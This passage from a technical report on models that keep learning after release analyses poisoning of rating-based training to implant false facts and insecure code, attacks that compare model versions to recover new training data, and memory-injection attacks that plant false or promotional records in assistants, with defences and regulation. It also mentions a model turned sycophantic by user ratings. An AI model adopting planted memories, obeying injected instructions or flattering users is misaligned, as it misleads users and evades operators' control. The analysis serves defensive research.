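$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

It widens the gap between the two. Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model is a very weak safeguard, even though both methods measure change against it. Suppose there are only two possible answers and training has raised the probability of the false one from 5 to 65 per cent. Then $r_\theta = \ln(0.65/0.05) \approx 2.56$ and $z_0 \approx 1.32$, and KTO still pushes the false answer's log-probability up with more than 99 per cent of the initial strength.

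### Why an answer that comes half the time is the most useful

An attacker would teach the model very little by ordering it to repeat a false sentence, as Tay's users did, and rewarding it for obeying, because it already obeys such orders nearly every time.

The effect is easy to calculate for a model that chooses between two answers. Let its preference for the false answer be a score $s$, so that the probability of that answer is $\pi = \sigma(s)$. Training on a thumbs-up moves $s$ in proportion to the slope of $\log \pi$, and this slope is $1 - \pi$. But the attacker gets to reward the false answer only when it appears, which happens with probability $\pi$. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to

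$$\pi\,(1-\pi),$$

which is largest at $\pi = 1/2$.

| Chance of the false answer | Push from one thumbs-up | Average push per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A rare answer changes the model a lot when the attacker gets it, but the attacker seldom does. If the attacker also gives the honest answer a thumbs-down each time, every figure in the last column doubles, and the best value is still one half. DPO leads to the same result, because a pair is useful only if it contains one answer of each kind, which happens with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$.

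Hillel and colleagues give much the same reasons in words. They also write that the attack works by choosing prompts for which $r_\theta$ is near zero at the start. But the two models are identical before training, so $r_\theta$ is zero for every prompt and its starting value can't distinguish good prompts from bad ones.

### What 200 poisoned ratings did

The standard experiment used 2,000 rated examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of rated answers and represented honest users. Hillel and colleagues simulated the records of the attacker's conversations rather than collecting them from a live service. Their main results are for Zephyr-7B-beta trained with KTO.

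They first tested an attacker with privileged access who could put finished examples straight into the training set, each with a normal question, a false answer and a thumbs-up. Afterwards the model chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, falling from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Training on ratings had taught the model new false information, although many researchers had thought it mostly affects a model's tone and caution.

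The next table gives the results for an attacker with an ordinary user's powers, again with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

| What the attacker wanted | Test | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, with the random-choice prompt alone | Multiple choice | 5% | 51% |
| The same, with the expected question added to the prompt | Multiple choice | 5% | 65% |
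| False financial news, such as a stock-market crash | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | Not stated | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open request for a program | Not stated | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions offered two options, so random guessing would also score about 51 per cent. The attack left the model about as likely to answer that the animal existed as that it didn't, which is still a large change from 5 per cent.

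The insecure programs connected to a website without checking its certificate, which proves the website is genuine. Without the check, someone on the same network can pose as the site and read or change what the program sends. This may be the most worrying result, because it also appeared when the model wrote programs freely. But it's hard to say how much of it the attack caused, since Hillel and colleagues don't report how often the model left out the check before the attack.

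False facts almost never carried over to open questions. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40 per cent poisoned, and the model still answered as it had before. It repeated the falsehood only when they poisoned 5,000 examples out of 10,000, and then in 16 per cent of answers. The privileged attacker had reached 93 per cent with 200 examples, so the model can clearly learn a false fact from ratings. The ordinary user's attack seems to fail because the model learns the false fact as the right response to a strange prompt, and mostly doesn't apply it when someone asks normally. Hillel and colleagues expect that more poisoned data would close this gap, but one preliminary result of 16 per cent is weak evidence for that.

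They suggest that insecure code was easier to teach because the model could already write it, and the ratings only had to make it more common than secure code, whereas a claim about an invented animal has to replace what the model would otherwise output.

The researchers also ran the attack with DPO. Its effects appear weaker than with KTO, although the researchers called them comparable. With DPO, the model picked the false claim in 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions, relative to the untrained model, and repeated it in 5 per cent of open answers. The attack may work with other training methods, but so far only KTO has produced the high success rates.

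### Count or share of ratings

A popular service has far more than 1,800 honest ratings for every 200 false ones. This protects it only if an attack's success depends on the share of ratings that are poisoned, rather than the number. In the experiment with 250 poisoned web documents, success depended on the number.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples of false financial news among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. This test used half as many poisoned examples as the standard experiment, and their share fell from 10 to 1 per cent. The rise above the 34 per cent baseline shrank from about 47 to 39 percentage points. If it had shrunk in proportion to the share, it would have been around 5 points.

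Part of the explanation may be how they trained. In one pass through the data, the total push from $P$ poisoned examples is roughly

$$\text{total push} \approx \frac{\eta\,P\,g}{B},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ the average push of one example and $B$ the number of examples in each update. The experiment used batches of 33 whatever the size of the dataset. With more clean data the model went through more updates, but each poisoned example still made up one thirty-third of its own batch. The size of the dataset appears nowhere in the formula.

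If a service instead calculates one update from everything it has collected since the last release, $B$ is the size of that whole dataset and $P/B$ is the poisoned share. Jackson and colleagues write that real-time training needs large batches because users' reactions are a noisy signal. Large batches may therefore also protect against an attacker who can poison only a few examples, although developers often take larger steps with larger batches, which would undo some of the benefit.

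Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so a two-hour round covers about 33 million. A single user could send 100 requests in an afternoon, but could hardly send 330,000, or one per cent of the round, unnoticed.

The formula also assumes that honest ratings don't counteract the attacker's. That was probably true in the experiment, as Hillel and colleagues suggest, because few of the honest examples can have been about invented animals or that week's stock market. On a real service, many people ask about the stock market and some of them rate the answers, so their ratings would counteract a false headline about it. An attacker would do better to target a small company, a minor politician or a rarely used programming library.

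Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for single organisations, trained on the reactions of their own staff. A malicious employee would have to outweigh far fewer people than someone attacking the model shared by all users. Longer tasks may also make an attack easier, because Cursor expects to receive fewer reactions as its agents work for hours at a time, and each reaction would presumably count for more.

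Having many users doesn't dilute a bias that most of them share. The GPT-4o ratings came from a service with 500 million weekly users. No single user's ratings mattered, but enough users liked agreeable answers to shift the model.

### Account limits and filters

If each account can rate at most ten answers a day, submitting 200 ratings takes one account 20 days, or 20 accounts one day. The limit affects few honest users, since most rate less than that, but it is only as effective as the company's checks against fake accounts. Cursor's signals are somewhat harder to fake than a thumbs-up because they come from work in an editor. An attacker could automate that work too, for instance by setting up throwaway projects and running a script that keeps the edits the attacker wants to reinforce.

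Counting separate accounts is probably more useful than limiting each account. The company could ignore praise for a surprising claim until people with no apparent connection to each other have rated it well. The model would then learn more slowly about rare subjects, which receive few ratings.

Filters could also check the prompts, which are easy to recognise in the experiment because they contain the false answer and tell the model to pick at random. Searching for a fixed phrase won't be enough, since Hillel and colleagues varied the wording and the attack worked just as well. It would be better to discard a rating whenever the answer copies a claim from the prompt. This would also remove honest ratings from people who ask the model to correct a letter or shorten a report, but those ratings are a poor source of facts.

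Another possible filter is to ask the model the question without the rest of the prompt. If the model then almost never gives the answer that the user praised, the rating may reflect the attacker's instructions more than the quality of the answer. Hillel and colleagues didn't test any filters, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they can't examine.

The attack's success also depends on how a company uses the ratings. In the experiment, the model learned only from ratings. OpenAI combines them with other reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe, so a false claim with many thumbs-up might still earn a low reward. KTO and DPO learn from each rating directly, but some companies instead train a separate model to predict what users will like and use its predictions as the reward. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work with that extra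 step.

### Tests before release, and going back

A general test of ability probably won't reveal the damage. The general-knowledge score stayed about the same in all of these experiments, so a company that only checks whether a new version is worse overall would have released the poisoned models. Insecure code is easier to test for than false facts, because an ordinary program can search for a missing certificate check, and Hillel and colleagues used one. To test for false facts, the testers would have to guess which claim the attacker had chosen.

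After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping one, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. These changes are sensible, but testers can't spend days trying out a model if the next version is due in five hours. Cursor could still have testers examine one version a week and compare later versions with it, which is also the remedy for a slowly poisoned anomaly detector.

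OpenAI could repair its model fairly easily because it knew which update had caused the trouble and still had the previous version. A company that releases several versions a day may first have to find out when a bad habit began, which would require keeping old versions and asking each the same questions. Returning to a version from before the habit began would also discard whatever the model had since learned from honest users.

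## What successive versions of a model reveal about new training data

An outsider can ask an old and a new version of a company's model the same questions to find out what data the company added in between. Both versions share most of their training data, so differences between their answers come largely from $X_k$, the production data collected since the last update. The company can make the same comparison to find out when a fault began.

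The effect is easiest to see in a battery detector that keeps an average temperature. Suppose a user can look up this average. After 1,000 readings it is exactly 20 °C, and after one more it is 20.01119 °C. The new reading must have been

$$x = 1{,}001 \times 20.01119 - 1{,}000 \times 20 \approx 31.2\ \text{°C}.$$

Neither average alone reveals any single reading. If the detector takes in 100 readings before it shows a new average, the same subtraction gives only the average of those 100. Rounding both averages to two decimal places also helps protect the readings, because the estimate could then be wrong by up to 10 °C.

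### Reconstructing an update from a hundred answers

A neural network has no such simple equation, so *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) trained a second network to interpret the differences. It attacked classifiers for handwritten digits, small colour photos, and places in New York described by when Instagram users checked in.

The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to both versions of the classifier and subtracts one set of confidence scores from the other. To learn how these differences relate to the new training data, the attacker builds a similar classifier, updates 10,000 copies of it with known data, and trains the attack network on the results. The attacker needs data similar to the victim's and, in the main experiments, also needs to know the classifier's design.

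When the update consisted of a single record, the attack correctly identified the record's category 97 per cent of the time for places, 96 per cent for photos and 68 per cent for digits. Guessing would have been right about 29 per cent of the time for places and 10 per cent for the other two. The attack could also reconstruct the new photo, with about half the error of a randomly chosen photo from the same category.

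With 100 new photos, the attack correctly identified the most common category among them in 29 per cent of tests, about three times the rate for guessing. When the attacker tried to reconstruct all 100 records, the results for photos were 60 per cent better than using the average of the attacker's own pictures in each category, but those for digits were only 5.5 per cent better. A convincing reconstructed digit therefore depends a lot on the attacker's existing knowledge of what digits look like.

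Salem and colleagues call their setting simplified. They tested updates of at most 100 records, all of them new. When the attacker's own data were check-ins from Los Angeles, the attack's accuracy against the New York classifier for a single record fell only from 97 to 89 per cent.

### A score for phrases that became more likely

For language models there is a simpler method, which needs no similar training data. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, defined a differential score, which adds up how much the probability of each word in a phrase has risen. If $p$ is the old version's probability and $p'$ the new one's,

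$$\text{DS}(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,p'(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) - p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\,\big].$$

A five-word phrase can score at most 5.

Suppose a satellite operator retrains an assistant on its latest incident reports, one of which contains the phrase "battery heater failed during eclipse". These are invented probabilities for each word, given the words before it:

| Word | Old version | New version | Rise |
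|---|---|---|---|
| battery | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| heater | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| failed | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| during | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| eclipse | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| **Differential score** | | | **1.801** |

The five words of a routine phrase, "battery charge is within limits", might have probabilities of 0.002, 0.29, 0.50, 0.41 and 0.90 in the new version. Multiplying each phrase's probabilities shows that the new version is about twice as likely to write the routine phrase as the confidential one. An attacker who has only the new version and looks for its most likely phrases will therefore find the routine one first. But if the old version's probabilities for the routine phrase were 0.001, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90, its differential score is only 0.001.

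The attacker doesn't have to know the phrase in advance. A search program can start with every word in the vocabulary, keep the ones that rose most, try every next word after each, and again keep the best. In the example, it might still miss the phrase, because "battery" rose by only 0.001 and the program could drop it before reaching "eclipse". An attacker who already suspects a problem with the battery heater can start the search from "battery heater".

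Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the score on a model trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They then retrained it from scratch with copies of an invented five-word phrase in the data. The scores depended on how often the phrase appeared and how rare its words were:

| Phrase | 5 copies | 50 copies | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words only | 2.83 | 3.91 | 3.96 |
| Rare and common words mixed | 0.23 | 3.04 | 3.92 |
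| Common words first, rare words last | 0.74 | 1.59 | 2.89 |

One experiment added real messages from an internet discussion group about the Middle East to a model's training data. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in those messages. Given only the word "Turkey", a search using both the old and new versions of the model ranked this sentence second. A search using only the new version did not include it in the top 10,000 results.

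Without any starting word, the search still revealed the subject of the new messages, but its results mixed real sentences with invented ones. Under a variant of the score that divides each rise in probability by the old probability, "Arab governments invaded Turkey", which appeared nowhere in the messages, scored about as high as "Little resistance was offered", which appeared 12 times. An attacker with no other information couldn't have told which was real.

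### Update size and the number of versions

Combining a sensitive record with a lot of other new data did little to protect it. When the researchers retrained from scratch, the mixed phrase with the middle number of copies scored 3.04 both without extra data and with as much extra data as the original training set contained. The extra text made the phrase a smaller share of the training data but did not contradict it, just as clean text dilutes a backdoor's rare trigger without contradicting it.

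Continuous learning usually starts from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, and this tends to leak more. With the same large amount of extra data, continued training gave the phrase a score of 3.27. Extra data did reduce the leakage of some real sentences. Under continued training, the score of one that appeared 12 times fell from 174 to 47 on the variant scale when the extra data was 5 per cent of the original set. But adding more data didn't reduce the score steadily, so an operator can't calculate a safe batch size from these results.

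Another round of training on unrelated data before the release had a much larger effect, reducing the score from 3.27 to 0.26, so an attacker who misses the version released directly after an update loses most of the signal. A service that releases a version every five hours gives attackers more chances to get that version, and each update covers a shorter period.

The time at which a record was added can also be sensitive. *Timing is Everything* (2026) describes an earlier attack, entry inference, that tries to work out which update first included a record. For a clinic that updates its model every week, this could reveal when a patient first came in. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) proved for a simple average that membership inference works better with the sequence of versions than with the last one alone, and they found the same in experiments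 with trained models. But they designed the method for privacy audits, in which the auditor chooses when to insert a test record, and a real attacker will rarely have that control.

### Do the early results hold for larger models?

Many companies now build on a public language model and fine-tune it on their own data. Anyone can download the public model and use it as the old version. It can also replace the thousands of reference models that made membership inference on language models take so much computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the public model this way and focuses on words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. When the fine-tuned model predicts a word correctly, the public model usually does too, so comparing them reveals little.

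The topic of the new data is fairly easy to recover. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and counted which tokens the fine-tuned version favoured more than the base model did. These tokens indicated the topic of the fine-tuning data even when the researchers had mixed in twice as much unrelated text. In a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code, the method separated the two topics and also found a group of capitalised word fragments from the headings of the training documents. In models with deliberately added biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

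Kocher and colleagues intend their comparison to help auditors, but an attacker could use it too. It yields a list of words, which reveals much less than the sentences Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered. An attacker who can download the parameters of both versions could also use the method in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), which looks for text that would have trained the model equally well. That text may differ from what the developer used.

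The early finding therefore holds in larger models for topics and, as the deletion experiments below show, for text that the attacker partly knows. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated the attack on a commercial service that mixes data from millions of users in each update and shows only finished text. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 on a public model, but a code editor doesn't normally display the probability of every word. Comparing the two models would also pick up everything Cursor itself had taught Composer 2.

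### Deleting data can expose it

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a company to delete their data. The most thorough way to remove it from a model is to retrain the model without it, which researchers call exact unlearning. But this produces two versions of the model whose training sets differ by the data the person wanted to remove.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested how much an attacker gains from having both. If $p$ is the probability of the next word before deletion and $p'$ the probability afterwards, the attack scores each word by

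$$\log q = \log p' + w\,(\log p - \log p').$$

With $w = 2$, the value used for the smaller of the two models, the attack ranks words by $p^2/p'$, where $p$ is a word's probability before deletion and $p'$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose a medical model completes the sentence "The patient has …". After deletion, the probability of asthma rises from 40 to 45 per cent and that of psoriasis falls from 30 to 5 per cent. Using only the old version, the attacker would guess asthma. With both versions, the scores are 0.36 for asthma and 1.8 for psoriasis, so the attacker picks psoriasis.

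The researchers fine-tuned two open models on BBC news, deleted a tenth of the data, and gave the attacker the first half of each deleted sentence. The table shows how often the attack completed the sentence exactly.

| Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

On 1,000 invented patient records, having both versions raised the success rate from 14 to 21 per cent. The deletion worked well against anyone who had only the new version. Comparing the two versions added less for Llama, which had already revealed a lot before the deletion. In further tests on Phi-1.5, the gain shrank as the model trained for longer on the same data and memorised more of it.

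Deleting records can also affect people whose data remains. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) cites research in which removing some records could make others vulnerable to membership inference when they had previously been safe from it.

### A risk missing from the satellite list

The only risk Weber and Franke list specifically for continuous learning is that large amounts of poisoned production data could make the model unusable, which they classify as a loss of availability. Their data-extraction risk covers historic mission data, and they have no separate entry for live data that enters the model through an update.

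The omission could matter because recent data can be more sensitive than older data, even though live data becomes historic once the model has trained on it. An insider who compares this week's fault detector with last week's might learn about a fault that the operator is still trying to fix. Weber and Franke's limits on access and their advice to withhold confidence scores would help here too. Gated retraining makes updates less frequent, but an insider could still compare the versions before and after each update.

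### What an operator can do

Larger batches are worth using to protect ordinary records, but the experiments give little reason to rely on them for rare ones. Wu and colleagues tried a similar defence for deleted text, adding up to ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed. This made the attack only slightly less successful and more than doubled the resources needed for training.

Limiting the model's output is a more reliable defence than adding random noise to its scores. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the attack recovered less private text when the new version revealed only its most likely next words, as a phone keyboard does with its suggestions. Salem and colleagues found that noise reduced the accuracy of one attack by 17 per cent but barely affected another.

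Differential privacy blocked the attack on phrases but made the model much less accurate. On a dataset of about 900,000 words, with $\varepsilon = 5$, the score of a phrase with 50 copies fell from 3.94 to 0.0005. The model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23 to 12 per cent, and it mostly produced very common words. The loss of accuracy should be smaller with a larger dataset.

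Differential privacy can reasonably protect one person's records within an update. It can't hide the whole update, because a new version that revealed nothing about the new data would have learned nothing from it. If an operator releases ten versions, each retrained from scratch with the same record at $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for that record can weaken to $\varepsilon = 10$. If the operator instead continues training and uses the record only once, later updates don't weaken its guarantee further.

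Withdrawing the old version stops new users from querying it, but an attacker may already have saved its answers. The attack on photos needs only the answers to 100 fixed inputs, which an attacker could collect after every release. Nobody can recall an open model that others have downloaded, and some phones will keep running an old version for weeks.

Withdrawing old versions also seems to conflict with Weber and Franke's advice to keep them for rollback, but storing them where users can't query them removes most of the conflict. The conflict returns when the operator puts an old version back into service, because anyone who saved answers from the faulty release can then compare them with the old version's answers. The old version may also contain data that someone has since asked the operator to delete, so the operator would have to repeat the deletion before using that version again.

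## Assistants with memory: live data that persists without retraining

An assistant can carry production data from one task to the next without any change to its parameters. Many assistants now save notes about a user's preferences or about how they solved a task, and retrieve the relevant ones when a similar request comes in. Developers call these saved notes the assistant's memory.

Let $M_t$ be the memory before task $t$, $R$ the program that picks out relevant records, and $W$ the one that writes new ones. Then

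$$y_t = f_\theta\big(x_t,\,R(x_t, M_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup W(x_t, y_t).$$

An assistant with memory changes only its stored records $M$, whereas continuous learning changes the parameters $\theta$. In both cases a bad input can affect later outputs, including other people's if users share a memory. An instruction hidden in an e-mail normally acts once, but a stored one can act whenever the assistant retrieves it. A new record can also take effect sooner than Cursor's five hours, because it can influence the next request with no release test in between. ECSS would still class such an assistant as offline learning, since its parameters are frozen.

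Repair looks much easier. A memory record is usually readable text, so an operator who finds a false one can delete it without retraining the model.

Deleting one record may not be enough, though. Suppose a satellite operator's assistant reads a forged supplier bulletin and stores the note "battery B may run at up to 35 °C". A week later, an engineer asks for a handover summary. The assistant retrieves the note and stores a new one, "alarm for battery B raised to 35 °C". If the operator deletes the first note, the second remains and looks like the operator's own decision.

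*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, therefore separately measures how long the original record survives and whether its content spreads into new or rewritten records. It also distinguishes word-for-word copies from reworded and partial ones, which a search for the original wording would miss. To clean up properly, the operator needs a log of which records the assistant had retrieved when it wrote each new one. The alternative is to restore the whole memory from an earlier date and lose the genuine notes written since.

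### MINJA: planting records by asking questions

The best-known experiment is MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025). The attacker is an ordinary user who can ask questions and see the answers but can't open the memory. The researchers assume that all users share one memory, which they say is common because agents work better with many past examples.

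In the medical version, the attacker wants the agent to look up the wrong patient when another user asks about a particular patient. The attacker asks normal-looking questions about that patient and adds a false claim that the data has moved to another patient's record. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the system stores the question and the reasoning as an example for later tasks. The attacker gradually shortens the claim until the stored questions look ordinary.

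Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. For each row of the table, they tried nine swaps, such as one patient for another. They sent 10 or 15 attack questions per swap, mixed with 30 to 50 questions from regular users.

| Task | Model | Attack questions that produced a poisoned record | Later questions answered with the attacker's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients swapped | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
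| Health records, drugs swapped | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, products swapped | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Average success rates were 98.2 per cent for planting records and 76.8 per cent for the whole attack, but the second figure exceeded 70 per cent in only half of the settings. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 percentage points for health records and shopping, and by 10 points for multiple choice.

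The attacker benefited greatly because the regular users' questions had nothing to do with the patient, drug or product under attack. When somebody later asked about that patient, for example, the attacker had probably written nearly all the relevant records.

### Six genuine records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) changed this condition. They attacked a health-record agent with 50 wordings of the false claim, first when its memory was empty and then when it held six genuine records, only two of which concerned the targeted patient. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

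| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

The genuine records seem to help in two ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they mostly crowded the planted ones out of the three places. Llama accepted almost all the false claims but followed the correct examples when answering. In the last row, the attacker had planted four records, so six genuine and four false ones would exactly fill the ten places, and retrieval would exclude none of them. The attack was still less successful than with an empty memory.

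Sunil and colleagues conclude that the original conditions were idealised and that a hospital with millions of records would be much harder to attack. The first conclusion is convincing, although they tested only one pair of patients and two fairly small models. The second is doubtful because an agent retrieves only the records most similar to the question, so millions of records about other people may not do much to protect a newly admitted patient.

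Dong and colleagues' own figures support this. When they raised the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent for swapping patients, but only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent for swapping drugs, and hardly at all for shopping. They suggest that questions about different patients are short and similarly worded, so genuine records about other patients can displace the planted ones.

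The retrieval method may matter too. Sunil and colleagues ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A stored question with an extra sentence is therefore at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues mainly compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning, which should be less sensitive to a few extra words.

*MemPoison* (2026) identifies another simplification in earlier attacks, which assumed that the system stores what it receives unchanged. Many systems first extract what seems important and rewrite it. The paper presents an attack that survives this step, so rewriting isn't a dependable defence. A separate benchmark of ten agents, also called *MemPoison* (2026), found that memories that keep whole passages were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened attacks somewhat, and splitting text into individual facts weakened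 them more. Content that arrived through tools or from other agents did more damage than what users typed, so outside documents may be a bigger problem than the malicious colleague in MINJA.

### Attacks that wait

To study how such attacks develop over time, Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina simulated 2,614 multi-step attack sequences against agents with memory. They sorted the sequences into chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The Regina researcher writes in The Conversation that checks of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions.

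An agent with a planted trigger behaves normally until the relevant request arrives, like a backdoored model. Notes can also drift slowly from the original rule, much as an anomaly detector can be poisoned gradually, so a check has to compare each new note with that rule and not only with the previous note.

Some sequences also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect. A tester who stopped when the signs faded would have declared the agent safe. The researchers therefore recommend judging whole sequences of interactions. Their attacks were simulated, so the figure of 2,614 does not show how common such attacks are, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out. iXBT also describes a test by Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, in which injected instructions altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries and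 so reached later sessions.

The false record can also be about the user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store an invented fact about its user, and the stored fact then influences later conversations.

Even without a delayed attack, a single test is weak evidence of how safe an assistant will be as it keeps adding to its memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* compared eight memory designs in simulated office assistants and found that the same agent's safety changed substantially as records accumulated. The risk was often visible in what the agent retrieved, before it had written an answer, which suggests that an automatic check would be useful at that point.

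### Companies that ask to be remembered

Attempts to plant memories now occur outside laboratories. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes a marketing practice in which some company websites include a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

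Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by e-mail. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft found no criminals among the senders. Free software for making the buttons was available online.

The figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the request. It does say that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported earlier. Microsoft sells an assistant and security software, so it has reasons to present the threat as serious and its own product as protected, but the requests are good evidence that companies are trying to get assistants to store them.

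These buttons also get around a Microsoft safeguard that separates the user's instructions from outside content. The company's text enters the assistant as the user's question, so the safeguard may treat it as an instruction from the user.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quoted him after Microsoft published its report. His account is compatible with Microsoft's if by "attackers" he means criminals and spies. But he gives no count, and an attack designed to lie dormant would be slow to appear in incident reports. It is reasonable to treat biased recommendations as a present problem and theft or sabotage through memory as a plausible one.

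### Protecting a memory

Programs that judge whether each new record is trustworthy have performed poorly so far. Sunil and colleagues tested a system that gave every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and left the agent without any memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were attacks. The scoring even used the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for new questions.

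Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for suspicious questions. Given a description of the patient swap, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient data but none on the shopping agent. Given a general warning, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients. Checking records one at a time can also miss attacks that combine several harmless-looking records, as *MemIncept* demonstrates.

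**Recording the source** of each memory is more useful, although it prevents nothing by itself. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint proposes storing each record's origin, the type of source and whether the user confirmed it. A rule can then prevent a note taken from a web page from changing a payment address. Any record derived from another must also keep the original source, or the forged battery bulletin will look like an internal decision after one summary. For Microsoft's buttons, the system should record that a link supplied the words.

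Source records also help investigators. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) found that in successful attacks on certain agents, the agent always read from memory before sending an e-mail. Investigators can see this pattern only if the agent's log includes every memory read.

**User confirmation** would probably stop many of the marketing requests, because few people who wanted a summary would agree to store an advertisement. It doesn't protect a shared memory if the attacker is the one confirming. People asked to approve dozens of notes a day would also get used to clicking "yes", so it makes sense to ask only about records that change whom the assistant trusts or what it may do.

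**Contradiction checks** work best against an authoritative source outside the memory. For their Stanford student project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at planting records, but an agent that could look up the true value often still answered correctly. Comparing memories only with each other is weaker, since the attacker may have written most of them. A genuine change of address also contradicts the old address, so a contradiction should lead to a check rather than automatic deletion.

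**Expiry** limits how long a forgotten record can do harm. But if a record's trust score halves every 30 days and the agent ignores anything below 0.5, a planted record that starts at 1.0 stays in use for 30 days, while a genuine one that starts at 0.8 drops out after about 20. Dong and colleagues also note that an attacker can act just before the victim asks a question. Expiry is better suited to unconfirmed notes than to lasting facts such as a patient's allergy.

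**Separation between users** removes the direct route MINJA depends on, unless the attacker takes over another user's account. It is probably the most effective single measure against a malicious colleague, but users lose access to each other's useful examples. It does nothing against a poisoned document or button, which reaches the victim's own memory. An operator could share only records that a second person has approved, much like gated retraining on a smaller scale.

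*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that letting an assistant store and retrieve more improves its performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunity. In Sunil and colleagues' results, going from three retrieved records to ten raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from about 6 to 38 per cent.

Kasabji also recommends that a person approve payments, contracts and other irreversible actions. The approver should see which stored records the assistant relied on and where they came from, because a payment to a false account looks normal to someone who sees only the assistant's request.

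## Rules for models that change after release: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Regulators normally approve one version of a medical device. If the device contains a model that keeps learning, the version in use will soon differ from the one the regulator examined. American law therefore lets a manufacturer get future changes approved in advance. The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for all high-risk systems and adds one for systems that keep learning.

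### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application before a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that the maker described in a "predetermined change control plan" and the FDA authorised along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan:

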